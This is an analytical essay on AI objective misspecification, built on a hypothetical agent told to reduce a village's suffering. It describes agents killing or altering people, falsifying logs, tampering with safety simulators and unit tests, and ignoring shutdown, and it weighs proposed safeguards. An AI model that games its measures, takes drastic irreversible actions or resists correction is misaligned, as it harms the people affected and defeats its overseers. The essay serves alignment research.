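After the agent removes all unpleasant feeling, the villagers can still enjoy things, so nearly everyone would agree that their lives can go well or badly. Suppose the agent then removes pleasant feeling too. The villagers still see, think, make plans and keep promises, but nothing feels good or bad to them.

Some philosophers hold that only what affects a person's conscious experience can affect her welfare. If they also think that experience matters only for how good or bad it feels, they must conclude that nothing can help or harm these villagers any more. On this view, the agent could treat the villagers as it liked once it had removed their feelings.

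Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, by contrast, deny that a being needs any consciousness to have welfare. They point out that a person's desires can come true while she is asleep, and that she might naturally say on waking that her life had improved. One reply is that a being must at least be capable of consciousness. They object that a being could have this capacity all its life and never use it, and that it would be odd if an unused capacity determined whether it had welfare.

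They also imagine a being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences, until they give it a single unchanging experience of a white visual field. Its achievements surely don't start to benefit it then. Mild, constant pleasure wouldn't make the difference either. This is a good argument against the view that a being needs some conscious experience, of whatever kind, to have welfare. But someone can accept it and still think that friendship, say, is good only for a being that can feel something about its friends.

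In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) use John Rawls's political conception of a person as someone with a sense of justice and a conception of the good, which roughly means someone able to deal fairly with others and to form and pursue her own aims. They argue that neither ability requires sentience, which they define as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. In their view, what people owe one another shouldn't be reduced to promoting some feelings and minimising others. Their subject is future AI systems, but the argument would cover the villagers too. The potter could still recognise an unfair bargain without resenting it, and she would still have a right to a fair one. This can't be the whole of morality, since newborn babies and most animals have neither ability, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't deny that sentience may also matter.

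It is also doubtful that people would keep these abilities if they lost all feeling. The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied patients with damage to the front of the brain who felt much less emotion than before. They did well on intelligence tests but made disastrous decisions in their own lives. One of them spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against two dates for his next appointment, then accepted at once when Damasio picked one for him.

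## Why an incomplete objective is pushed to extremes

Every objective the village agent has followed so far leaves out something people care about. A human helper given the same instructions would usually stop short of extreme measures, but the agent kills everyone, sterilises them or rebuilds their brains. It can reach such results in two ways, which need different remedies.

### Indifference and competition

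Sometimes an objective gives no weight to something valuable, and what happens to it depends on how much effort each option takes. When the agent first minimised total suffering, it killed the villagers only because killing took less effort than removing their unpleasant feelings. If removing those feelings had taken 9 units of effort, one less than killing, the villagers would have kept 80,000 units of happiness and the agent's score would have been the same.

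In other cases, preserving something valuable makes the objective harder to achieve. As long as the villagers can grieve, some of them will, so an agent trying to reach zero suffering has a reason to remove their capacity for grief. It would do so even if leaving that capacity alone took no effort or resources.

A tiny reward for happiness is enough to fix indifference, so the agent stopped killing people it could operate on once happiness counted, even if only as a tie-breaker. Competition is harder to fix because the agent weighs the reward against the suffering it would have to accept, and a tiny reward is too small to outweigh that suffering.

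Stuart Russell writes in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables in a situation "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". This doesn't always happen, because indifference alone doesn't push anything to an extreme. An agent that doesn't care what colour the villagers' doors are will probably leave them as they are, since repainting them takes effort. Competition with the objective is a more dependable cause, because it always pushes the neglected thing in the same direction.

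### A worked example of competition

Let x be the villagers' freedom from suffering and y their capacity to feel and respond to what happens to them. Neither can fall below 0, and their sum can't exceed 10. The true value of the villagers' lives is √x + √y. The square roots give each good diminishing returns, so going from 0 to 1 adds a full unit of value, while going from 9 to 10 adds only about 0.16. The designer leaves y out of the objective, so the agent maximises x alone.

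| Stage | x | y | True value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 2 | 5 | 3.65 |
| Spare room used up | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| Later | 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| Later still | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At the start, x and y add up to 7, so the agent can raise x by 3 without lowering y. This corresponds to treating illnesses and making the work safer, and it brings the villagers to (5, 5), the best state available. But the agent's objective doesn't reflect that, and x can still rise. Each further unit of x lowers y by one unit, and the agent continues until the villagers feel nothing at all, which leaves them worse off than if it had never started.

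The designer would have little warning. Suppose she checks on the villagers when x reaches 3, 4 and 5, and finds true values of 3.97, 4.24 and 4.47. Their lives have improved with each increase in x. If she assumes that y will stay at 5, she'll expect a value of 5.40 when x reaches 10. Her observations are accurate, but she made them all while x could still rise without reducing y. During that period, an agent that optimizes only x behaves exactly like one that optimizes the villagers' welfare.

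Watching for longer helps less than one might hope, because when x reaches 7, true value is only 0.09 below its peak, a drop that would be easy to miss in any real survey. True value doesn't fall below its starting level until x is about 9.72, when the agent has covered more than 96 per cent of the distance. Most of the loss comes at the end because the last unit of y is worth far more than the fifth.

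Adding y to the objective may not help. If the agent maximises x + wy, with a fixed weight w, it still goes to (10, 0) whenever w is below 1. If w is above 1, it goes to the opposite extreme, (0, 10), where the villagers feel everything and have no relief. Only an objective with diminishing returns keeps the agent between the two. An agent that maximises √x + w√y with w set to one half, half the correct weight, stops at (8, 2), where the true value is 4.24. In this example, including diminishing returns matters more than getting the weight exactly right.

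The example assumes that freedom from suffering and the capacity to feel compete. David Pearce would deny this, since he thinks people could keep the capacity to respond to events while feeling only different degrees of well-being. If he is right, the limit of 10 on the sum is wrong, and an agent could raise x to its maximum without lowering y. The agent might still destroy the capacity to feel, but only because that was easier.

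### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that this pattern doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Their model has four parts:

- **Attributes:** a state of the world has L attributes that a person cares about, and her utility rises with every one of them.
- **A limit:** only some states are possible. Having more of any attribute uses up some of the limit, so lowering one attribute makes room for more of another.
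- **Floors:** each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- **A partial objective:** the agent's objective rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one. The agent changes the world step by step until its score is as high as possible, or grows forever if nothing stops it.

The paper's first theorem is that if an agent eventually settles in some state, every attribute left out of its objective must be at its minimum there. If one of them were higher, the agent could lower it slightly, which would let it raise an attribute that is included and get a better score, so it would not have settled yet. This is why y falls to its minimum in the square-root example.

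An attribute at its minimum need not be a disaster, since the minimum may be quite high. The second theorem gives the conditions under which utility falls to any given level, however low, or below it. The agent will eventually push utility that low if an ignored attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every partial objective if and only if the states that are both possible and at or above the given level of utility form a compact set. Loosely, this means that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

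The argument for the second theorem starts from the acceptable state with the agent's highest score. If an ignored attribute can still fall in that state, the agent can lower it to raise its score further. No acceptable state has a higher score, so the new state must be unacceptable.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a simpler test that is sufficient for the compactness condition. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility a person gains from a small increase in the attribute, divided by the amount of the limit that increase uses up. The test requires that sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, that utility and the limit are both sums of separate terms, and that the amount of the limit used per extra unit of an attribute never falls below some positive minimum.

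The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but they include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. In the paper's simulation, total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls below where it began. The same happens whichever two of the four attributes the designers choose.

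### Does the result apply to suffering?

An objective that counts only suffering is certainly incomplete, so it meets the most basic condition, but it meets some of the others only partly.

The square-root example passes the sensitivity test, but y can't go below 0, so true value can't fall below 3.16. The first theorem therefore applies, and the loss is limited. If the true value were √x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm, it would fall without limit as y approached zero. Which formula fits better depends on one's theory of welfare. For a hedonist, losing the capacity to feel distress reduces happiness by a finite amount. Someone who thinks, like Martha Nussbaum, that no amount of one good makes up for the lack of another would find the logarithm closer to the truth, although enough x can still make up for any particular loss of y in that formula.

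Some things a designer might forget to include in the objective can get extremely bad. Suppose the objective counts the villagers' suffering but not that of animals. A villager's happiness can only fall to nothing, but the animals' suffering has no obvious limit, because the agent could breed enormous numbers of them and use them in painful experiments to find cures.

In the theorem's proof, the agent can always use more room to improve its score, but an agent that minimizes suffering has no use for more room once total suffering reaches zero. This is why the operation that removes all unpleasant feeling leaves the villagers with 80,000 units of happiness instead of driving everything else they value to its minimum. Some of those things also don't compete with freedom from suffering. Friendship prevents loneliness, for example, so an agent that hadn't yet removed the capacity for loneliness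 would have a reason to protect friendship.

This protection weakens if the agent is uncertain. An agent that can never be sure that suffering will stay at zero always has something to gain by making it a little more certain. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, applies this kind of reasoning to modest targets. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* describes a factory AI whose designer wants exactly 15 widgets, no more. The penalty is the square of the amount by which the AI misses. If v is the number it makes, the expected penalty is

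(average of v − 15)² + variance of v.

An AI that makes 15 widgets on average has dealt with the first term. It can still reduce the second term by making its output more predictable, which might lead it to seize control of its suppliers or get rid of people who could interfere.

In the village, a cautious designer might ask for 2,000 units of suffering, the amount the cure leaves, in the hope that the agent will choose the cure. But suppose the cure leaves either 1,000 units or 3,000 with equal probability. The average is right, but the result always misses by 1,000, so the expected penalty, which is the square of the miss, is 1,000,000. The agent can bring the penalty to zero by removing all unpleasant feeling from 95 villagers and making each of the other five suffer exactly 10 units a year, which totals 2,000 over 40 years. A modest target can therefore reward drastic control, though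 the reward may not outweigh the effort. A designer who penalized the agent's effort enough could still get the cure.

### Goodhart's law

People often group results like these under Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the usual wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law covers two kinds of failure. Hospital pain scores could improve while patients were in as much pain as before, so the scores stopped measuring pain. A better instrument could fix that problem. It could not fix the one in the square-root example, where x measures freedom from suffering perfectly throughout but stops being a good guide to how well the villagers' lives are going.

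Marklund and colleagues describe a case that closely resembles removing pain. A software agent runs an electricity grid, and its objective rewards it for having few power cuts and for passing regular safety tests in a simulator. Most of the cuts are protective and happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the grid still passes. Cuts become less frequent, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. Protective cuts do for the grid roughly what pain does for a body, and the agent removes them because its objective penalizes them, just as an objective to reduce suffering would penalize pain.

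A designer could forbid an agent from removing the capacity for pain once she had thought of that trick. Marklund and colleagues argue that she could never think of every such trick, and they try to calculate how much she would have to tell a very capable agent to avoid a catastrophe, which they define roughly as a result well below what she would get from an agent that acted without any knowledge. For example, an untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless, while a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the whole world to achieve it.

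Their main theorem is that a safe objective must contain at least D/p bits of information, where p is the best chance a capable agent has, on average, of bringing about a particular outcome it aims at, and D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The bound is divided by p because the agent may find that one safe outcome is impossible and need another. If any given outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, the designer needs to list about a million safe outcomes. They suggest that describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes.

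The theorem assumes that an agent that learns how good one outcome is learns nothing about how good any other is. This is plainly too pessimistic about human values, since anyone who learns that it would be wrong to remove the potter's capacity for grief can guess that it would also be wrong to remove her neighbour's. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by grouping equally good outcomes into clusters, and argue that the number hardly changes because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. This may be true of narrow clusters, but a broad one, such as all the futures in which the villagers are alive, healthy and unaltered, is much easier to reach than any single future within it. So the theorem is stronger evidence that a designer can't list everything than that she can't teach an agent general principles.

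They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Under fairly mild conditions, even an objective that contains very little information can do some good if the agent's power to pursue it is limited by the right amount. The square-root agent would do no harm if it could raise x no higher than 5. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable objective and limit exist. A designer who knew exactly where to stop the agent would already know a lot about the value of y.

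### Near misses

So far, leaving something out has taken away part of what makes the villagers' lives good. Some mistakes would instead make them suffer more than they did before. On his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik uses the term "near miss" for an objective that is almost right but goes disastrously wrong. He compares it with a completely unrelated objective, such as making as many paperclips as possible. An agent with that objective would have no particular interest in creatures that can suffer, but one with nearly human values might create a great many of them.

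Tomasik's simplest example is an agent with a perfect description of what people value but one wrong sign, so that it minimises what it was supposed to maximise. A more accurate description makes the result worse. He hopes this is unrealistic, and several teams could check one another's work to prevent it, but people do make such errors. In 2016 a member of Hillary Clinton's campaign staff was asked about a suspicious email and replied that it was "legitimate" when he meant to type "illegitimate". Hackers then got into the campaign chairman's account, whereas a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

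Tomasik thinks a reversed sign is especially dangerous in objectives about suffering. If paperclips are rare, an agent meant to make them that minimises them by mistake can't destroy many. Suffering may also be rare compared with how much there could be, but an agent meant to reduce it could create an enormous amount if its objective were reversed. Suppose the future will contain one-millionth of the suffering it could possibly contain. An agent that works properly can remove that millionth, while one with the wrong sign can add nearly all the rest. On these figures, giving an agent the objective does harm on average if the chance of a reversed sign is more than about one in a million. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic, and he has no settled view on whether the worry outweighs the good that concern for suffering does.

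A more ordinary mistake could have a similar effect in the village. Suppose the designer rewards the agent for each unit of suffering it relieves, which sounds close to asking it to reduce suffering. The cure earns it 38,000 points. It can then earn more by causing each villager 10 extra units of distress a year and relieving 8 of them. Over 40 years, this adds 32,000 points to its score and 8,000 units to the villagers' suffering. If it could injure and treat them more often, the extra suffering could exceed everything the cure had removed. Similarly, Tomasik cites reports of Buddhist groups that buy captive birds to free them, which gives hunters a reason to catch more.

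Near misses are not necessarily worse overall than unrelated objectives. Tomasik points out that an agent with nearly human values might at least avoid the worst forms of agony. A paperclip maximiser would simulate creatures in pain if doing so helped it make paperclips.

### Would the machine know better?

Richard Loosemore, a cognitive scientist, thinks this family of scenarios is incoherent. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he attacks the idea that a machine told to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on a dopamine drip. He asks how a machine could be so intelligent that nobody could stop it, yet still believe that being kind to people might mean violently forcing something on them. Most people would question the sanity of a person who suggested the same thing.

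Loosemore also has a more careful version of the argument. An intelligent machine would know that its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are vague, its probabilities may be mistaken and it has to cut long calculations short. Suppose its programmers tell it that the drip results from a design error and conflicts with what they intended. The scenario works only if the machine replies that it doesn't care. Loosemore calls the assumption behind this reply the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", and finds it in Muehlhauser and Helm's genie. A machine that treated its conclusions as beyond question while knowing they might be wrong would contradict itself. He expects it would notice this and redesign itself to be safer.

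The usual reply is Bostrom's point that knowing what someone intended is different from being motivated by it. A call-centre worker paid by the number of calls he finishes may know that his employer wants customers to get help and still hang up on difficult callers.

If a machine had concluded that its designers wanted the drip, their protests would be excellent evidence that it was wrong. But the village agent never draws a conclusion about what its designers wanted. It concludes that killing everyone brings total suffering to zero with the fewest resources, and this is true. Even if it doubts its own reasoning as much as Loosemore would like, it will get the same answer each time it checks the arithmetic. So a capable machine can, without contradiction, pursue a fixed number while knowing that its designers regret choosing it.

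Loosemore's argument does hold for a machine whose goal is to do what its designers intended. Such a machine would change its plan when they objected, and the better it understood them, the safer it would be. His argument is a good reason to build that kind of machine, but not a reason to expect every intelligent machine to become one.

Loosemore thinks building one would be easy, because the programmers could add code that compares the machine's plans with what they say they want. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI objected that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains so that they approved of everything. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of his essay, Loosemore answers that a machine required to ask first would have to ask before rewiring anyone. He says it would skip the question only if its designers had ranked efficiency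 above everything else, and that ranking efficiency lower would be trivial.

Yudkowsky and Loosemore are talking about two different designs. If the machine is designed to seek a high approval score, Yudkowsky is right, because rewired programmers would give it a very high one. If the machine must ask for approval before it acts, Loosemore is right that rewiring people first would break the rule. But calling this safeguard "trivial" goes too far, because somebody has to specify which plans need approval and what counts as an honest answer from an unaltered person before there is a machine clever enough to help.

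Loosemore also suggests basing a machine's motives on a very large number of weak constraints, none of which can override the rest. He believes that human minds work this way, and counts about seven billion people as successful examples. The idea partly resembles the square-root objective, where each further cut to either good lowers the score by more than the last. A plan to kill everyone or take away their grief would conflict with so many constraints that the machine would probably reject it. But the surgeons who performed lobotomies and the doctors who operated on babies without anaesthesia also had minds of this kind, so sensitivity to context doesn't rule out extreme mistakes, though it makes them less likely.

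### What current AI systems add

Modern language models support part of Loosemore's case. Older scenarios tended to imagine a machine that received a crude goal first and came to understand people later. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that developers now begin by training a model on a vast amount of human writing, so it has to learn early what people mean by words such as "helpfulness" and "honesty". Such a model would probably understand that someone who asks it to reduce suffering doesn't want the villagers dead. Designers can build on that understanding, which Muehlhauser and Helm's genie lacked. But the essay also acknowledges that a machine can understand a concept without having any motive to act on it.

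The behaviour of coding agents suggests that this gap is real. Marklund and colleagues cite recent reports of agents that modified unit tests, the small programs that check whether a piece of code works, to score better on benchmarks. The agents probably didn't do this out of ignorance, since a model that can write working code has almost certainly read a great deal about what tests are for. Modifying the tests corresponds to silencing the measure in the village example.

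This is much weaker evidence about what a model would do to people. Training may have given it strong habits against harming people but no comparable habit of protecting test files. Marklund and colleagues say that most known examples of this behaviour are benign and that changing the objective usually fixes them. A more direct experiment would put a model in charge of a simulated village, explain the purpose in words and score it on a number that omits part of that purpose. The researchers could then see which of the five routes it took. They would need to keep training it long after the easy improvements had run out, because until then a model that followed the score might act exactly like one that followed the purpose.

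## What can be added so that the objective protects its subjects

A designer who can't list everything people care about can still add rules that limit how the agent reduces suffering. To test such rules, suppose again that the cure didn't help five villagers, and that all 2,000 remaining units of suffering are theirs. These five have good reason to want something more drastic.

### Asking permission

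The most familiar addition is a limit on how the agent may reduce suffering. The agent may not kill anyone, or alter anyone's body or brain, unless that person understands what will happen, is free to refuse, and agrees. No amount of suffering prevented can justify breaking this limit.

If the villagers refuse, the agent can't kill them or remove their pain or other unpleasant feelings. It can still cure them, because sick people usually want treatment, although anyone who declines keeps her 400 units. But an agent whose target is the log can still falsify the entries, since changing numbers in a book does nothing to anyone's body. To prevent this, the designer would need to add a right not to be deceived.

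Newborn babies can't agree to anything, so the limit, read strictly, forbids both heart surgery on a baby and the anaesthetic that should go with it. Hospitals ask the parents and expect them to act in the child's interests. An agent with the same duty needs a theory of those interests, and if the theory is that less suffering is better, the agent will remove the baby's capacity to suffer. In 1980 the philosopher Joel Feinberg suggested a better standard, that adults hold some of a child's rights in trust and shouldn't close off choices she could make when she grows up. This standard allows an anaesthetic, which wears off, but not the removal of the capacity for grief. But it would also make a two-year-old in constant pain wait until she was old enough to decide on a permanent operation, even if nothing else could relieve the pain.

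Animals never reach an age at which they can consent. If the agent needs a cow's permission, it can't vaccinate her, and if it doesn't, the rule gives her no protection. A designer might instead penalize the agent for harming animals. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether agents built on language models will accept a loss to spare an animal, by showing them one in their path and what they would lose by avoiding it. Every model tested drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. A penalty protects an animal only when the agent gives her safety more weight than the loss from avoiding her.

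People who don't exist yet can't refuse a change either. An agent that changes what the villagers' children will inherit needs at most the parents' permission, because a rule requiring the children's own permission would also make it wrong to have children. The designer could forbid all inherited changes. This would preserve later generations' capacity to suffer, but it would also stop the agent from preventing hereditary diseases by changing what children inherit.

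### Counting relief only for people who remain

The designer can change what counts as relief instead of limiting the means. For each villager and each year, let b be the suffering she would have had if the agent had done nothing, and s the suffering she actually has. The agent earns b − s points for that year if the villager is alive with her capacities intact, and no points otherwise.

The cure earns 38,000 points and the other four routes earn nothing. Killing the villagers or removing their feelings leaves nobody whose relief counts, and falsifying the log doesn't change s. The agent can't gain points by hurting people and then relieving them, because b excludes injuries the agent caused. This works better in the village than the limit on means does, but it runs into problems with ordinary medicine.

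Someone under a general anaesthetic can't feel pain for a few hours. Her capacity isn't intact during that time, so the agent earns nothing for sparing her the pain of surgery and has no reason to give her the anaesthetic. The objective can be amended to treat a capacity as intact if it will come back, but it must come back within a time limit tied to some purpose of the patient's, such as getting through an operation. Without that limit, the agent can earn almost 40,000 points by sedating the whole village for 40 years and waking everyone on the last afternoon.

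Palliative sedation is a harder case for a rule that capacities must stay intact. When nothing else relieves a dying patient's breathlessness or delirium, doctors sometimes sedate her, and they may keep her unconscious until she dies. Her capacity to suffer would return if they stopped the drug, but they don't stop it, so it never does. If "intact" means that the capacity will return, the agent has no reason to relieve her last days. If it means only that the capacity could return, the agent may sedate healthy villagers for life. A rule about capacities omits the differences that matter, which are that she is close to death, that other treatments have failed, and that she or her family has accepted the sedation.

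Suppose one of the five asks for a cingulotomy, an operation on the anterior cingulate cortex, knowing that it may leave him less able to concentrate or to start things. That damage is permanent, so a time limit doesn't help. If the operation would end his bodily pain, refusing his request leaves him with 240 units he could have avoided. Most people would let a well-informed adult make that choice. And when a dentist removes the nerve from a tooth, the tooth permanently loses its capacity to hurt, but few people would say the patient has lost anything important. So "intact" has to mean something like "still able to do and feel what matters to this person" rather than "unchanged". The person is usually the best judge of that, so the designer again has to ask permission.

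The scoring rule also needs the ban on killing. If one healthy villager's organs could cure three of the five, the agent would lose at most 400 points and gain 1,200 by killing her.

### Penalising lost options

Another way to avoid defining "intact" is to measure what an action makes impossible. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, propose giving the agent this score:

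task reward − β × d

Here d measures how far the agent has moved the world from a baseline, such as what would have happened if it had done nothing, and β sets how heavily that counts. For d they use relative reachability. Let R(x; y) be how easily the agent could get the world from state x to state y, with 1 for a state it is already in and 0 for one it can't reach. Then

d = the average, over all states z, of max(R(baseline; z) − R(current; z), 0).

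If the time needed to reach a state doesn't matter, and each state can be reached either with certainty or not at all, d is the share of all states that the agent has made unreachable. For example, a sick villager can be in one of four states: ill, well, altered so that she has no unpleasant feelings, or dead.

| Result of the agent's action | States still within reach | d |
|---|---|---:|
| Still ill | ill, well, altered, dead | 0 |
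| Well, but the illness could return | ill, well, altered, dead | 0 |
| Well, with the illness gone for good | well, altered, dead | 0.25 |
| Altered | altered, dead | 0.5 |
| Dead | dead | 0.75 |

If the agent must choose one route for the whole village, and its task reward is the suffering it prevents, a permanent cure scores 38,000 − 0.25β, removing all unpleasant feeling scores 40,000 − 0.5β, and killing scores 40,000 − 0.75β. The agent removes all unpleasant feeling if β is below 8,000, cures people if β is between 8,000 and 152,000, and does nothing if β is above 152,000.

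The calculation therefore penalises eradicating a disease. A world in which smallpox can't return has fewer reachable states, and the formula counts that loss even though nobody wants to reach them. It also doesn't prevent the agent from silencing the measure, since the agent could always restore the log. Krakovna and colleagues chose a penalty over an absolute ban because a ban would be too inflexible. For example, an agent barred from all irreversible actions couldn't break eggs to make an omelette.

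Alex Turner and colleagues developed the idea into attainable utility preservation (AUP), which looks at how well the agent could pursue a set of extra goals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, set out one version of its penalty, which comes to

the sum of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|, divided by the sum of Qᵢ(doing nothing),

where Qᵢ is how well the agent could achieve extra goal i after the action. The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses, which helps to discourage the agent from building up particular abilities.

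In the village, this can penalise curing the villagers more than killing them. Suppose the extra goals are bringing in the harvest and building a bridge, and the agent needs the villagers' help with both. If it does nothing, it could achieve 4 units of the first and 2 of the second. After the cure, the healthy villagers would raise these figures to 7 and 5. If everyone were dead, the figures would fall to 1 and 0. The penalty is (3 + 3)/6 = 1 for the cure and (3 + 2)/6, or about 0.83, for killing everyone.

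The designer could penalise only losses, an option that Krakovna and colleagues mention and that *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses. The cure would then carry no penalty, while the penalty for killing would still be 0.83. But villagers who can't grieve could harvest and build as well as ever, so removing all unpleasant feeling would carry no penalty either, unless someone had included an extra goal that depends on grief.

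The choice of baseline can also cause problems. If the agent compares the world with the way it started, it has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it. If the agent instead compares the world with one in which it never acted, it may undo the good it has done. In another example, an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt, then puts it back to be smashed because the vase would have broken without the agent. A village agent of this kind might save a woman from a fatal illness, collect its reward and then kill her. Krakovna and colleagues propose comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, so that the agent is penalized for a change only once and gains nothing by reversing it. With this baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility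 avoided such behaviour in grid worlds, which are small, simple simulations made of squares.

Later researchers have had trouble applying these measures beyond those simulations. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) describes them as usable only in relatively simple environments, because they require observable states. Overman and Bayati add that AUP requires working out the best way to pursue every extra goal, offers no principled way to set the strength of the penalty, and can't guarantee how often the agent will do harm. Their method replaces the extra goals with scores from a group of overseers and adjusts the penalty after mistakes.

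*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions a simpler method that researchers have also tried for agents built on language models, a guard that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. A similar guard in the village might well stop the agent from operating on everyone, but it would also stop the cingulotomy a patient had asked for.

All these penalties treat doing nothing as harmless. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that researchers who study side effects use inaction as a baseline to measure an agent's impact, not to judge how good the outcome is. In the village, an agent that does nothing has no impact by that measure, but leaves 40,000 units of suffering.

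### Stopping before the maximum

The designer could also make the agent satisfice, Herbert Simon's word for accepting any result that is good enough. If 2,000 units of suffering is good enough, the cure qualifies, but so does killing everyone or removing all their unpleasant feelings. An agent that picks the option requiring the least effort will kill everyone. One that picks at random among the three has a two-in-three chance of doing something terrible.

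Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a more careful method in 2016, called quantilisation. The agent starts with the plans a trustworthy person might try, weighted by how likely that person is to choose each one. It ranks them by its objective, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to their weights. If the trustworthy person would choose a murderous plan once in 100,000 times and q is one hundredth, the agent will choose one at most once in 1,000 times. An agent that maximised the objective would choose such a plan every time if it scored best.

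This method doesn't make any of the five routes impossible, but it makes the drastic ones unlikely. The protection weakens if the agent chooses often. With a new plan every day for 40 years, it makes about 14,600 choices, so in the worst case it would pick a murderous plan about 15 times. The agent also inherits the habits of the people its list of plans is based on, and a list based on American psychiatrists of the 1940s would include many lobotomies. Finally, the agent rarely finds an exceptionally good plan. If hardly anyone would have thought of the full cure, even the best hundredth of ordinary plans might leave 12,000 units of suffering.

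Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, thinks that some researchers should concentrate on preventing the futures with the most suffering, because avoiding a range of terrible outcomes should be easier than achieving one ideal outcome. One of his suggestions is a simpler, less ambitious backup goal that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety checks. In the village, if the agent's main plan would kill or alter someone, it might instead give painkillers to anyone who asked for them. Gloor acknowledges that it would be difficult to choose checks that people with different values could accept, and to make sure the checks worked at the right time.

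Gloor offers this as advice to researchers, not as a goal for a machine. It would make a bad goal because an agent told to make extreme suffering as unlikely as possible could kill everyone. Gloor writes that, for people focused on suffering, human extinction isn't the main reason to worry about AI.

He also raises a problem for satisficing. An agent whose only goal is to protect a single paperclip needs few resources to do so and can use the rest for precautions, which might include detailed simulations containing minds that suffer. Similarly, an agent satisfied with 2,000 units might simulate thousands of suffering villages to make sure the real one stayed below its limit, unless its objective also counted the simulated villagers.

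### An agent that has to learn what people want

Stuart Russell would remove the fixed objective. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports his three principles: a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and it should learn about them from human behaviour. Russell's *If We Succeed* (2022) describes a mathematical version called an assistance game, in which only the person knows what she wants, but the machine's score depends on how well things go by her standards.

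A simple calculation shows why such a machine would ask before acting. Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that removing the potter's unpleasant feelings would be worth 40 to her and a 20 per cent chance that it would be worth −100. If it operates without asking, the expected value is 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 100 = 12. If it asks first, and she refuses whenever the operation would be bad for her, the expected value is 0.8 × 40 = 32. In general, if U is the unknown value of an action, then

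average of max(U, 0) ≥ max(average of U, 0).

The left side is the value of letting her decide, and the right side is the best the agent can do without her. For the same reason, the agent has nothing to lose by letting people switch it off. Russell adds that the agent will tend to leave alone anything whose value it doesn't know, so it could protect the villagers' grief even if nobody had listed grief as important. It would also gain nothing by falsifying the log, because the log would only be evidence about what people wanted.

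The design blocks all four bad routes if the villagers would refuse them and the agent is unsure enough to ask. An agent that is certain gains nothing by asking, even if it is wrong. In 2018 Ryan Carey showed that an agent of this type can ignore an instruction to shut down if its designers gave it mistaken starting assumptions.

It is also unclear whose preferences count. Russell's first principle covers only human preferences, so a cow's suffering matters only if people care about it. He notes that newborn babies lack the rich preferences of adults, so the agent can't learn from a baby whether she would want to be able to grieve. Adults also disagree. If 60 villagers want a drug in the well that removes all distress and 40 don't, the agent can't satisfy everyone, and it needs a common scale to compare the strength of their wishes. Russell lists that comparison among the unsolved problems,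 along with what to do about the preferences of evil people.

The difficulty is greater for future people. *Is AI Alignment Possible?* (2018) argues that people's present preferences are about as poor a guide to alien states of consciousness as the preferences of their ancestors ten million years ago were to colonising space. This is a reason to doubt that the villagers could usefully vote on David Pearce's plan for their descendants to feel only different degrees of well-being. The comparison exaggerates the problem here, though, because the villagers have all met cheerful people.

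The theory also doesn't settle what the agent should do if it can change what people want. Russell asks whether a machine should serve a person as she is in 2022, as she will be in 2035, or some average of the two. He worries that it could gradually mould her preferences until they were easy to satisfy. If the agent had to serve the wishes the potter held on the first day, it would have no reason to mould them, but when she was 70 it would still be serving what she wanted at 30. Using an average would only weaken the agent's reason to mould her preferences.

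A compromise would be to let her change her mind freely about everything except being altered. Her original refusal to be altered would stand until she withdrew it without prompting from the agent. But it would be hard to recognise prompting from an agent that ran the village and talked to her every day.

### Judging the change as well as the result

In *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019), Nadisha-Marie Aliman and Leon Kester think that objectives go wrong partly because they score only the final state of the world. They list six perverse instantiations. Two are Nick Bostrom's, the frozen smiles and the electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres. Two come from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who imagines a machine that must make all people happy. It might kill everyone, since "all people are happy" is true when there are no people, or it might lobotomise everyone.

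A broader measure of welfare would catch some of these. Psychologists use one called PERMA, which stands for positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. Lobotomised people would probably score badly on most of it. But Aliman and Kester's two examples would still pass. A machine told to make all people flourish might kill everyone, or it might secretly commit genocide until the few people left, who know nothing about it, all flourish and their high scores are accurate.

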